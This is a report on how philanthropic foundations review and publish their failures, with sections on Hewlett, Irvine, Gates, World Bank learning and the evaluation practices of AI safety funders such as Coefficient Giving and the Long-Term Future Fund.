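Irvine provides the best evidence for reviews. After outsiders examined its after-school programme, the teaching improved and the grant to each city fell. Irvine brought in those outsiders about three years before it published its failure report, so the improvement is evidence for an honest review halfway through a strategy but doesn't show whether publishing one helps.

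An honest admission of failure can steer money away from a good idea if the admission is based on incomplete evidence. The Gates Foundation acknowledged that many of the small schools it funded had disappointed, and turned to other strategies, before the good results from New York came in.

Hewlett, Northwest Area and Irvine all committed large sums to neighbourhood programmes based on plans that nobody had properly tested. They could not have learned to avoid this from one another's failure reports, because all three programmes began between 1996 and 1999 and the first of the reports came out in 2007.

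Chapin Hall's *Learning for Community Change* (2005) drew on interviews with foundation board members and other experts in community programmes, and concluded that useful learning "doesn't happen by accident." It advised boards and staff to agree on what they meant by learning, since some funders equated it with evaluation and others with university research. The advice is sensible, but interviews can't show whether foundations that followed it made better grants.

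Hewlett's own record is a closer test, because Paul Brest was president both when it published its neighbourhood report and when it launched its strategy to change how individuals give. One lesson of the neighbourhood project was that Hewlett had started measuring results too late. The donor strategy was a year old when the report appeared, so Hewlett still had time to apply that lesson. It seems to have learned only part of it, because it set a numerical target this time but was again slow to measure the result that mattered.

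### Lessons that few people read

Foundations publish too few failure reports for anyone to study how readers use them. World Bank staff, by contrast, complete a report on results and lessons when a project ends. *Learning in World Bank Lending* (2025), by the Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, examined whether staff use these lessons and other knowledge in new projects.

The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group found that project teams mostly don't use the bank's completion reports. In its case studies, teams relied far more on experience passed on informally from earlier or current projects than on the lessons in those reports. The bank also learned little from cancelled projects. Staff treated the reports as a requirement, and the bank's culture discouraged them from sharing failures openly.

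In one case, Zambia's government asked for other countries' experience of building roads with manual labour, including Kenya's. The staff member who received the request didn't know of any, and only later discovered that a colleague had written it up.

The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group had also found in 2014 and 2015 that most staff learned informally, so ten years of published findings about the problem had not changed the habit much. Informal learning can help because a trusted colleague can pick out the one lesson that matters from hundreds of pages. But it works badly for small countries and new kinds of work, where there may be no experienced colleague to ask.

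The evaluators had little doubt that weak learning harmed the bank's projects, but they acknowledged that nobody had measured the harm. Their belief is plausible, but the link between learning and project results still needs evidence.

Some parts of the World Bank do better. Researchers in its Africa Gender Innovation Lab work alongside lending teams for about a year at a time. The bank's Independent Evaluation Group reports that the lab's work on a programme for women entrepreneurs influenced 20 projects in 15 countries. The bank's water specialists run a help desk that about half of their colleagues use each year. If foundations work the same way, someone who writes a failure report could probably do more good by phoning the few funders about to try something similar than by posting the report online.

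### Does outside scrutiny improve results?

The strongest quantitative evidence found for this report is about aid agencies' disclosure rules. *When Does Transparency Improve Institutional Performance?*, by Honig, Lall and Parks, uses ratings of about 20,000 projects that 12 agencies financed in 183 countries between 1956 and 2016. Agency staff and independent evaluators rated each project from 1 to 6 on whether it met its objectives and used its resources efficiently.

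Over the years, most of these agencies came under policies that let outsiders request documents. Some policies also let them appeal to an independent body if the agency refused. The researchers compared the change in project ratings after each kind of policy took effect with the change where it hadn't. RAND used the same basic method for the Gates teaching programme.

Overall, the policies raised the average rating by only 0.02. Policies without independent appeals were associated with a fall of 0.07, too small to distinguish from chance. Policies with independent appeals raised the average rating by 0.29, enough to move a project from the middle of the ranking to almost the 60th percentile. Making disclosure the general rule, with exceptions only for compelling reasons, had no significant effect.

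Their explanation is that staff take more care when they expect outsiders to see their work. In 2011, an activist in the Turkish city of Bartın asked the World Bank for information about a disaster recovery project. The bank refused, and two appeals failed because the bank didn't hold the records. But answering them took so much of the Ankara office's time that staff began to follow the bank's rules more closely, even though there was no published document for them to learn from.

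This is discouraging for voluntary failure reports. Hewlett's approach resembles the policies that had no measurable effect, because Hewlett decides for itself when to withhold an evaluation and readers have no legal right to appeal.

The comparison is loose, however, because aid agencies answer to governments, and a right to demand documents differs from a funder's decision to explain a failure. The estimate for policies in general is also imprecise because it covers only 12 agencies, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to +0.2. Honig and colleagues, whose funders included Hewlett, got similar results with a separate measure of success for World Bank projects, so more generous scoring by staff probably doesn't explain the gain.

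A funder that practises hits-based giving should be especially cautious about this evidence, because the ratings measure whether projects met their stated objectives. Taking care helps a project meet its objectives, but it could also lead staff to choose safer ones.

### Can celebrating failure excuse the funder?

The historian Benjamin Soskis worried in *Philanthropy's Preoccupation With Airing Failures Is a Mixed Blessing* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2017) that talk of bold risks can hide a funder's own part in a failure. Sean Parker, a former president of Facebook, had written that in philanthropy "being wrong is as valuable as being right." This is true only if the funder learns enough to justify the losses, and other people often bear much of those losses.

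Soskis's main example is Mark Zuckerberg's attempt to transform the schools of Newark, New Jersey. Zuckerberg said it would offer valuable lessons for future giving, but rarely mentioned the disruption to the families whose schools had changed. Analysts still disagreed about how much the project had helped students.

An admission can also be too narrow. Soskis compares some apologies to pleading guilty to a lesser charge. In 2016, the head of the Gates Foundation acknowledged mistakes in its support for the Common Core, a set of shared standards for American schools. The foundation had underestimated how much help schools would need and had failed to involve teachers early enough. Both mistakes were in how it promoted the standards, and the admission did not cover the standards themselves.

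Defenders reply that philanthropy is society's risk capital. They argue that if every failure brings disgrace, foundations will fund only what is sure to work, which governments can already do. Soskis also allows that one admission can lead to others. In 2016, the Ford Foundation's president apologised for leaving disabled people out of its work on inequality, after several had complained. Ford then began making its headquarters fully accessible.

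Funders are right to take risks, but they can do so without celebrating the ones that go wrong. They can also ask the people affected how a failure harmed them. A failure report can include critics, as Northwest Area's did with people who thought the foundation's worst efforts had been harmful.

### The problem of hindsight

People who know how a strategy turned out tend to remember the outcome as more predictable than it was. Suppose the lead pipe campaign loses its vote by 51 percent to 49. Interviewees will probably recall that residents never trusted the council, and a reviewer may conclude that staff ignored an obvious warning. If two voters in every hundred had switched sides, the same people might have praised the staff for their persistence.

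Documents from the time are the best protection against faulty memory. Irvine's board minutes show that some trustees had doubts before the foundation expanded its programme, so Walker didn't have to rely on anyone's recollection.

But even accurate minutes can mislead if reviewers read them only after failures. Trustees also worry about strategies that go on to succeed, so a foundation that never reviews its successes can't tell whether trustees' worries help predict failure. It should review some successes and some failures, using the same questions. Written forecasts help too, because nobody can adjust them after the result.

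### Learning without judging

Foundations increasingly describe this work as "learning". Michael Brown's *The Unfinished Work of Choosing Well* (October 2026) notes that the word appeared in nearly two-thirds of evaluation staff's job titles in a 2023 survey, up from one in five in 2015, and had overtaken "evaluation" for the first time. Brown welcomes the change as a corrective to real failings in how foundations had planned their strategies, but argues that the field still pays too little attention to how it makes judgements.

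The case for evaluating grants to learn from them is that a simple verdict of success or failure leaves out useful information. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Evaluation Through a Learning Lens* recommends asking what worked, under what conditions, and what could improve, instead of whether a programme worked. In *Disciplined Curiosity*, Maher and Verhulst (2026) accept that funders need fixed targets for accountability, but warn that such targets can leave little room to question the assumptions behind a strategy. Hewlett's donor strategy is a good example of this problem, since Hewlett could learn little from its 10 percent target about whether a smaller effort might have been worthwhile.

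Brown's complaint still seems right about decisions to renew or end a strategy. A board can learn a great deal about when a programme works and still have to choose between spending another $10 million on it and spending $10 million on something else. To choose, it needs a comparison of the two, which none of the five headings in Hewlett's evaluation guide requires. A learning team can make that comparison, but only if someone assigns it the task.

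### How much can failures reveal about judgement?

Results are a poor guide to a funder's judgement when even its good grants will usually fail. Suppose a board wants to know which of two portfolios its staff have built, and starts out thinking the two are equally likely. Each grant has a 10 percent chance of a large success in the better portfolio and a 2 percent chance in the worse one. If a success prevents 5,000 deaths, twenty grants would prevent an expected 10,000 deaths in the better portfolio and 2,000 in the worse.

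Then one grant fails. A failure has a 90 percent chance of happening in the better portfolio and a 98 percent chance in the worse one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new probability that the staff have built the worse portfolio:

0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 0.90) = 0.52

The board has moved from 50 percent to 52 percent. If it learned from a report only that this grant had failed, it would have almost no reason to trust its staff less.

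Now suppose twenty grants all fail, and each result is independent of the others. The chance of this is 12 percent for the better portfolio (0.90 to the twentieth power) and 67 percent for the worse one. The same formula gives 0.67 ÷ (0.67 + 0.12), or about an 85 percent chance that the portfolio is the worse one. A review of the whole portfolio can therefore reveal a lot that twenty people, each reading one report, would miss.

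A retrospective has to include the successes too, because a funder that publishes only its failures, however honestly, can make good judgement look bad. If the board sees only the nineteen failures, it will put the chance that the portfolio is the worse one at 83 percent. If it then learns that a twentieth grant succeeded, it should go back to 50 percent, because a success is five times as likely in the better portfolio.

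The calculation also assumes that the grants are independent and that their results are already known. The table shows how much less the board learns when either assumption is false.

| What the board knows | Chance that the portfolio is the worse one |
|---|---|
| One grant failed | 52% |
| Five independent grants failed | 60% |
| Twenty independent grants failed | 85% |
| Twenty grants failed, in four groups of five that each share a theory of change | 67% |
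| Twenty grants failed, all sharing one theory of change | 55% |
| No success is visible yet from twenty independent grants, and only a quarter of successes would be visible by now | 60% |

In the rows with a shared theory, we assume that half the grants succeed if their theory is right and none do if it is wrong. Staff who choose well pick a correct theory 20 percent of the time, and staff who choose badly 4 percent. Each grant still has a 10 or 2 percent chance of success, but grants that share a theory tend to succeed or fail together. Twenty failures are almost conclusive evidence against their shared theory, so the board should stop funding it. They are only weak evidence about whether the staff choose theories well, because even good staff choose a wrong one 80 percent of the time.

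Northwest Area was close to this position. Its partnerships shared a method, so their disappointing results were strong evidence against that method but weak evidence about the foundation's judgement in general.

Long delays have a similar effect. MacArthur's 1980s fellowships later contributed to the programme for dismantling Russian weapons, but a review after three years would have found no sign of that programme and might have recommended ending the fellowships. In the last row of the table, only a quarter of the eventual successes have appeared when the board reviews its grants, so twenty grants with no successes yet provide no more evidence than five completed failures would.

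Staff's initial confidence also affects what they conclude from failures. Staff who began 90 percent sure that they had built the better portfolio could reason correctly from twenty independent failures and still put the chance that it was the worse one at only 38 percent. This is a good argument for having someone else do the review.

Readers can still learn a lot about staff's judgement from a single failure report if it explains how they made the decision. Irvine's staff made a false claim to their board about the research behind their plan. That is a better reason to doubt their judgement than the failure of any one grant, and a reviewer could have discovered it before the programme began.

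Funders can also collect more results by forecasting the earlier steps. The lead pipe funder might predict how many towns will publish their test results, how many councils will ask for money and whether the bond will reach the ballot. With ten such campaigns, it would have thirty forecasts to check before any pipes were due for replacement. The forecasts within each campaign would be related, so they would provide fewer than thirty independent results. Staff who predict council meetings accurately may still be bad at spotting the rare grant that will prevent 5,000 deaths.

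## Which of these practices have AI safety funders adopted?

AI safety funders have adopted several of these practices, but they publish much more about why they made grants than about what the grants achieved. Coefficient Giving publishes a review of its work every year, admits some mistakes and has scored hundreds of its staff's forecasts. The Long-Term Future Fund published its reasons for individual grants. The clearest public evidence on results comes from one outsider's quick review of 23 small grants and from two surveys that Coefficient Giving ran itself.

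### Who the funders are

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest AI safety funder. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It committed $168 million to AI safety, AI security and building the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and it committed $352 million in August alone. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reported that it was on track to give $2 billion that year across all its causes, so AI now accounts for about half of its giving.

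The Long-Term Future Fund made small grants to individuals and new projects, mostly on AI risk in recent years. EA Funds, which ran it, counts more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million from 2017 until the fund closed in 2026, an average of about $43,000 each. The fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, started with about $1 million.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grants for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.3 million of recommended grants, mostly to AI safety groups. Its *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* estimated $10 million to $20 million for the main track of the next round.

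Longview Philanthropy advises large donors and runs a pooled fund, the Emerging Challenges Fund, which anyone can give to. About 2,000 people have donated, according to Longview's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*. The fund publishes an annual report. Macroscopic Ventures makes grants and investments.

Much larger sums may be coming. The OpenAI Foundation now funds work on making society more resilient to AI, and many Anthropic employees plan to give away part of their shares. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that OpenAI's and Anthropic's planned stock market listings would create $370 billion of new philanthropic wealth. If donors spent a tenth of that each year, they would give more than 30 times what Coefficient Giving gave to all causes in 2025, though only part would go to AI safety.

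The table shows which practices these funders, and GiveWell, have adopted, and whether each one tells readers about results or only about reasoning.

| Practice | Main example | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly review with lessons | Coefficient Giving | Mostly reasoning, with selected results |
| Scored forecasts | Coefficient Giving | Results, mainly of early steps |
| Public list of mistakes | GiveWell | The organisation's own errors |
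| Written reasons for grants | Long-Term Future Fund | Reasoning |
| List of grants, split by evaluator group | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Amounts only |
| Outside review of past grants | Long-Term Future Fund | Results |
| Survey of people in the field | Coefficient Giving | Results, as respondents remember them |
| Study of older philanthropy | Coefficient Giving | Other funders' results |

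### Yearly reviews that admit mistakes

Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, publishes a review every March. The newest, *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), focuses heavily on AI. Berger reports that grants for technical AI safety research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, and that staff made more than 200 such grants. Berger also admits to having wrongly expected, year after year, that AI progress would slow down.

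The letter's main example of success in AI is MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. Coefficient Giving made its first grant to MATS, of $250,000, in 2019, when it was a side project run by students. The first group had five fellows. MATS now takes around 100 people at a time and reports that more than 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Berger discloses that his wife works at MATS. This is a good result for an early grant, but MATS accepts only 4 to 7 percent of applicants. People who can pass that selection might often have entered the field without the programme, so the 80 percent figure overstates what it added.

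A year earlier, Berger (2025) admitted in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that Coefficient Giving had spent too slowly on technical AI safety research and was "now playing catchup". It had struggled to hire senior people, and its staff had been disappointed by the results of their earlier grants for this research. Berger thinks the staff then failed to notice how quickly better AI models were making it more productive.

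Berger's admission is valuable to any funder that reviews its past work, because a fair verdict on old grants can be a poor guide to new ones if the field is changing quickly. But the admission takes up only a few sentences, and Berger doesn't say which grants were disappointing, how much they cost or how staff judged them. Other funders therefore can't tell whether the research ideas were poor, the grantees were weak or the work came too early.

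The same review covers two other problems in AI. Coefficient Giving had long known that someone might steal the files that make up an advanced AI model, but for years nobody on its staff was clearly responsible for grants to prevent this. Berger also hadn't predicted how strongly opponents would organise against AI safety laws in 2024, and wondered, without giving an answer, whether safety advocates had made avoidable mistakes that added to the backlash. That question is partly about Coefficient Giving's own grants, since it funds many of those advocates.

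Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) has a section on lessons learned. One lesson was about hiring, since grants to reduce global catastrophic risks, including those from AI, grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022 while the number of programme staff only doubled. Another was about lead poisoning. Open Philanthropy received a promising report on the subject in 2021 but took two and a half years to launch a programme, after a series of delays that each seemed reasonable at the time.

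The third lesson concerned a grant to buy Wytham Abbey, an event venue in Oxford, for people working on catastrophic risks. Staff approved it when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX was promising the field huge sums, and FTX's collapse then made money scarcer. Coefficient Giving had agreed in advance to ask the grantee to sell the building if the venue was not cost-effective enough, and it later made that request. This is a good example of setting an exit condition at the start, in line with MacArthur's planning questions.

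Berger thought the mistake was failing to object to a purchase that critics could mock as an "effective altruist castle" and that hurt the reputation of people who had nothing to do with it. Berger didn't consider it a mistake that the grant fell below the new standard, because a funder that expects twice as much money should make some grants that look worse when the money disappears. Berger was co-chief executive at the time, so was not criticising a predecessor.

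Apart from the abbey, nearly all the AI-related mistakes in these reviews involve doing too little: spending too slowly, hiring too slowly and not making anyone responsible for a problem. They are probably real mistakes, and their effects could be serious if advanced AI arrives soon. But they are also the easiest kind for a growing funder to admit, because the remedy is to hire more people and give away more money.

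Coefficient Giving began as GiveWell Labs, a project of GiveWell, which keeps a public page listing its mistakes. Such a page is easier to find than a paragraph in an old annual review, and it lets readers see whether an organisation repeats its mistakes. It is less suited to reporting disappointing grants, because a grant can fail even when the decision to make it was sound.

### How good are the forecasts?

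Coefficient Giving's staff began writing numerical forecasts about their grants in early 2016, according to Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts*. When staff recommend a grant, they can add predictions to the write-up, each with a probability and a date. One prediction was a 70 percent chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two more European countries by January 2018. Once a prediction's date has passed, the person who made it normally marks it true or false.

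*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports that staff had made 2,850 predictions by March 2022. Of these, 1,345 were ready for scoring, and staff had marked 382 true and 361 false. The rest of the 1,345 were overdue or had no clear answer.

Staff were reasonably well calibrated, meaning that events they thought 60 percent likely, for example, happened about 60 percent of the time. At the low end, events to which they gave an average probability of 6 percent happened 12 percent of the time. The main exception was events they thought more than 90 percent likely, which happened only slightly more than half the time. There were just eight of these predictions, so presumably about three failed, but this is unlikely to be bad luck. If each event had a 95 percent chance of happening, three or more would fail less than 1 percent of the time.

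Calibration alone can be misleading, because a forecaster who says "50 percent" about everything will be perfectly calibrated if half the events happen. Prieto therefore also used the Brier score, which counts an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

A 70 percent forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't, so lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0. Coefficient Giving's average was 0.217, slightly better than the 0.25 it would have scored by always forecasting 50 percent.

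The score has three parts. The first is the error from poor calibration. The second, resolution, measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. The third is the score someone would get by giving every event the same average probability, which is 0.25 here because about half the events happened. Prieto reported a resolution of 0.037 out of a possible 0.25, which implies a calibration error of about 0.004:

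0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250 = 0.217

A calibrated forecaster would achieve the same resolution by forecasting 31 percent half the time and 69 percent the other half. Staff therefore knew only a little about which grantees would hit their milestones. One likely reason is that they made most of these forecasts in seconds or minutes. More careful research might improve the forecasts, but Prieto wasn't sure it would be worth the time.

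For comparison, untrained volunteers in the first year of the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, scored about 0.21. They answered different questions, which may have been easier or harder, so this doesn't show that they were better forecasters than the grantmakers.

The results may make staff look like better forecasters than they are, because most people scored their own predictions. Someone who predicted that a grantee would play "a lead role" in a campaign can be generous when deciding whether it did. Staff could also choose events that were easy to predict. Many overdue predictions belonged to grants still awaiting a renewal decision, and these predictions may differ from the ones already scored.

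Many of the predictions are about early steps, such as hiring a manager or finishing a report. Some are about the funder's own opinion, such as an 80 percent chance that staff will want to renew the grant. About half had a time horizon of two years or less, and only 13 percent had one of four years or more. So the scores are good evidence about whether staff understand their grantees, but weak evidence about whether they can spot the rare grant that greatly reduces the risk from AI. Prieto also reported that three-quarters of the organisation's focus areas scored better than 0.25, but didn't name them, so outsiders can't tell how well the AI team did.

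Berger's 2025 review said that staff still made and tracked predictions, and that forecasts are especially useful for catastrophic risks because other signs of progress can be scarce, but it gave no new accuracy figures. In 2022, staff averaged about one prediction for every $1 million they gave. At that rate, they would make about 1,000 predictions for Coefficient Giving's AI grants in 2026 alone, more than the 743 that staff across the whole organisation had marked true or false by March 2022.

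Staff may write fewer forecasts now, because they have shortened their investigations to move faster. A typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, and Coefficient Giving recently approved $10 million for a new mathematics and AI safety institute 12 days after the first conversation. Forecasts that take a few minutes fit this pace better than long evaluations, but the predictions section of the write-up was optional in 2022.

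GiveWell has tried something similar, gathering 660 forecasts about its grants from 2021 to 2023, of which 198 had results. It described its overall score as reasonable but thought it still had a lot to do to make the exercise useful.

### Publishing the reasons for each grant

The Long-Term Future Fund's managers publicly explained many of their grants soon after making them. EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019) covers grants totalling $875,150 to 21 grantees, and EA Funds' *August 2019* (2019) covers grants totalling $415,697 to 13. Oliver Habryka, one of the managers, also posted the April explanations on an online forum and answered readers' questions. Because the managers had explained their thinking, readers could criticise the grants, and some did so harshly.

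In August 2019, the Long-Term Future Fund manager most excited about a grant usually wrote its explanation. This was a sensible way to get a clear case for the grant, but it probably made the grants sound stronger than the managers as a group thought they were. The length of each explanation also depended partly on how much time its author had, and some were brief. For example, the fund's November 2019 write-ups include a $19,000 grant for research on how to learn unfamiliar subjects quickly, and the case for it relies mainly on the grantee's long record of independent research.

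These explanations cover the managers' reasoning but not the results, because the managers wrote them before the grantees had done the work. A later reviewer can still use them to compare what the managers hoped for with what happened, without relying on anyone's memory of the decision.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks evaluators, whom it calls recommenders, to estimate how much good each applicant would do with each extra dollar. A recommender might value a small group's first $100,000 highly because it pays for a researcher, and the next $100,000 much less. Jaan Tallinn, one of the fund's donors, decides in a similar way how much weight to give each recommender. Software uses these estimates to simulate many ways of dividing the money, and Tallinn can adjust the final amounts.

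In 2025, 12 recommenders worked in three groups, and the published list of grants shows how much each group recommended. The group that was asked to focus on freedom recommended almost all of the $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, while the main group recommended only $46,000. The list doesn't explain the difference, and it gives the purpose of most grants only as "general support". The main group may have thought less of the institute, or it may have expected the freedom group to fund it.

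The fund also published its estimates of how much it would give, which were far too low. It expected to recommend $10 million to $20 million in total but recommended $34.3 million. It expected the freedom group to recommend $2 million to $4 million of that, but the group recommended $14 million.

### What happens now that the Long-Term Future Fund has closed?

EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* confirms the fund no longer accepts applications or donations. The outgoing managers gave their reasons in *Closing the LTFF*. They thought they could do more good elsewhere, and other funders had begun making many of the same kinds of grants. Some of the grants they liked best also created legal or reputational risks for the charity that hosted the fund.

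The fund's managers handled the exit carefully. They kept control of up to three-quarters of the remaining money, mainly through a new joint fund named Lightcone Commons, which expected to give $15 million to $25 million in its first round. The rest went to the Transformative AI Fund. Where applicants had given permission, the managers forwarded almost all applications to Lightcone Commons. They retired the old fund's name because they thought its record reflected particular people's judgement and that a new team should not inherit that record.

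None of their reasons was about whether the fund's grants had worked. EA Funds calls the old fund "highly impactful" and says many good organisations got their first money from it, but doesn't estimate how much the fund's $35 million achieved.

The Transformative AI Fund has promised to publish a report every quarter, the first before the end of 2026. Its reports will contain totals by subject and grant size, assessments of impact, and detailed explanations of a representative sample of grants. Private grants will appear only in the totals. The impact assessments could improve on the old reports, but the fund will have little to assess at first because most of its grants will be only a few months old.

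### An outsider checks 23 grants

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), Nuño Sempere tried to find out what came of the grants from the fund's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. He left out five grants because of a possible conflict of interest and looked up the other grantees on Google and two online forums. At least two years had passed, so most projects should have produced something.

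| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48 percent, did at least as well as expected. Sempere couldn't judge another six, which accounted for more than a third of the money, so the true share could be anywhere from 48 percent, if all six failed, to 74 percent, if they all succeeded. Sempere followed up on some of the grantees who had left little trace online and found that they had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find, so it would be wrong to count them all as failures.

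Sempere published two of the individual assessments. One covered the fund's $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. His videos had averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected but pointed out that views matter only if they lead to something else, such as more researchers or donors.

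The other was a $50,000 grant to a community centre in Moscow for people interested in rationality and effective altruism. The centre's organiser reported that the grant had kept it open until 2020, after which it supported itself financially and moved online. Sempere judged that the grant had been as successful as expected. That judgement seems fair, but it relies heavily on the organiser's account.

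The review was deliberately quick, and "expected" meant what Sempere thought the fund could reasonably have hoped for, since the managers had not published probabilities. Still, grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied to do seemed to do much better than the others. A fund that relied too heavily on past experience would miss talented beginners, and people would have to work unpaid to gain that experience.

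Sempere found the success rate disappointing at first but then suggested that it might reflect the right amount of risk for hits-based giving. Counting successes can't show whether it does, because a hits-based fund's results depend on how large its best successes are. For example, a later grant from the fund, made in 2022, went to a doctoral student who was starting to do AI safety research on the side. He then went through MATS and founded Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. If the grant made that more likely, it could be worth more than all the successes in Sempere's table, but it would count as only one success.

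Sempere kept the other assessments private because publishing them could embarrass people who had taken reasonable risks, and a mistaken verdict could hurt someone's career. Some of the fund's managers read them and found them at least somewhat useful. Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor one of its large donors had already done a similar review.

Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, has also evaluated whether to recommend the fund to donors. Outside researchers have carried out commissioned studies of individual grantees, such as AI Safety Camp, which helps newcomers try out research.

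### Asking people what changed their careers

Coefficient Giving's largest published attempt to measure the results of its AI grants concerns people's careers. One of its teams, which gave away more than $150 million in 2025, funds training programmes, university groups, conferences and similar work to bring people into the field. In 2020 and 2023, the team surveyed people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, partly to find out what its grants had achieved.

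*The case for AI safety capacity building work* reports results from the second survey, in which 329 respondents named the four things that had most influenced their careers, without a list to choose from. Sixty percent named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. University groups were named most often, by 25 percent, followed by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, by 20 percent. Only 2 percent named MATS, which was still new at the time.

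The open question is a strength, because listing grantees would have prompted people to name them. The results make it hard to believe that these programmes had no effect. But the survey can't show how much the effect cost, because it reached people who had entered the field or were likely to. If ten students joined the field because of a university group, the survey results would look the same whether the group had introduced 100 students to AI safety or 10,000. The survey would also miss anyone a badly run programme had put off.

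People may also credit a programme for a career they would have had anyway. One grantmaker who praised the team's work said a career grant and a fellowship had been very important to them, but they would probably have ended up in AI governance regardless. In that case, the support may have saved them a year or two rather than created their career. That is a much smaller effect, though it could still be very valuable if AI is advancing quickly.

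The team was evaluating its own grants. It wrote the questions, sorted the answers and has kept the individual responses private. An outside researcher could improve on this by comparing people a selective programme narrowly accepted with people it narrowly rejected, and checking what both groups were doing three years later. The comparison would resemble MDRC's study of New York's small schools, but without a lottery the two groups might still differ.

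### Learning from older philanthropy

Open Philanthropy also tried to learn from earlier foundations. Its reading list includes a review of about 100 of the most successful foundation programmes since 1900, and studies of how well grants to influence government policy have worked. It also lists a study of how eight fields and movements began, including bioethics, environmentalism and the conservative legal movement.

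A list of the most successful programmes can show that a method sometimes works but not how often it fails. The study of new fields is more balanced because it also covers cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) and molecular nanotechnology, neither of which became a large scientific field.

Coefficient Giving has committed a lot of money to one lesson from history, that a funder can help create a major nonprofit. Its staff had expected that the best people to start an organisation would be those who wanted to run it, but they found many cases in which a funder had helped. In the 2026 letter, Berger cites the Center for Global Development, a research institute that the businessman Ed Scott helped start, as a reason to create new grantees. Coefficient Giving has since launched Project Tailwind to find people who could found AI safety organisations. It also approved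 $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far, for a new organisation named Resolution. The historical examples support trying this approach, but they don't show that a new organisation can use so much money well from the start.

The history project also includes work by Benjamin Soskis on nuclear security funding, a field in which MacArthur had supported the experts behind the Cooperative Threat Reduction Program years before governments needed them. Berger made a similar claim about AI in the 2024 review, arguing that grants since 2015 had prepared people to advise governments when ChatGPT suddenly made AI risk a political issue, and that policymakers would have acted more slowly without those grants. This is plausible, since few other philanthropists were funding such work at the time, but it is the funder's own account of its best result.

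## Which practices have AI safety funders left aside, and are their reasons good?

AI safety funders have mostly left aside the practices that would let outsiders tell whether a strategy had failed. As of December 2026, we found no public example of an AI safety funder commissioning an outside evaluation of a whole programme, setting dated goals for a strategy's results, scheduling a review that could end a strategy, or publishing a full failure report on a strategy or large grant. Their likely reasons mostly justify evaluating differently from Hewlett or Gates, but are weak grounds for not evaluating at all.

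### What comes closest

| Practice | Nearest public example | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation of a whole programme | Giving What We Can's assessments of two funds | Its purpose was to advise donors, not to measure what a programme had achieved |
| Dated goals for a strategy | Coefficient Giving's forecasts about single grants | A goal for the strategy as a whole |
| Scheduled review that can end a strategy | Coefficient Giving's yearly review | Published conditions for stopping |
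| Failure report | Coefficient Giving's account of its grant for the purchase of Wytham Abbey | Length, and a research or policy strategy as its subject |
| Published exit plan | The closing of the Long-Term Future Fund | Publication before the decision to close |

Giving What We Can last assessed the Long-Term Future Fund and Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund in 2023. *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* listed both among the next to reassess, but the Long-Term Future Fund has since closed. Giving What We Can disclosed a conflict of interest in assessing the Longview fund, because it had started the fund itself. It also had little time and limited access to information, partly because the fund wasn't designed with evaluation in mind.

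Coefficient Giving's published goals for 2026 are to give much more, to seek out more ambitious grants and to prepare for further growth. Berger writes in its March 2026 letter that it has no single theory of change for making AI go well and is funding a range of approaches. That is sensible when nobody knows which approach will work, but each still has its own route to success and could have its own goal and a date for reaching it. Coefficient Giving says that moving money isn't its ultimate aim, and treats the sums it commits as a sign that it is finding good opportunities. But those sums reflect its staff's judgment of the opportunities, which could be wrong.

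The most obvious subject for a failure report, or at least a retrospective, is Coefficient Giving's grant to OpenAI. A reader commenting on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruitment post from Coefficient Giving, thought the grant looked "fairly terrible" in hindsight and asked for public reflection on what went wrong. A retrospective might well conclude that the grant was a reasonable bet, but someone would first have to compare what staff hoped for when they made the grant with what happened.

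The Long-Term Future Fund handled its exit better. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* gives the managers' reasons and tells applicants where to go next. But it announced a decision the managers had already made, so it couldn't give grantees an exit plan from the start.

### A critic whom the funders had turned down

In 2025, Jason Green-Lowe published a long critique of how AI safety funders choose grants. He ran the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied the US Congress for AI safety laws. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Longview, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had all declined to fund the center, and it stopped work for lack of money. Green-Lowe had an obvious grievance, but he sent the five funders a draft a week before publication so they could correct factual errors.

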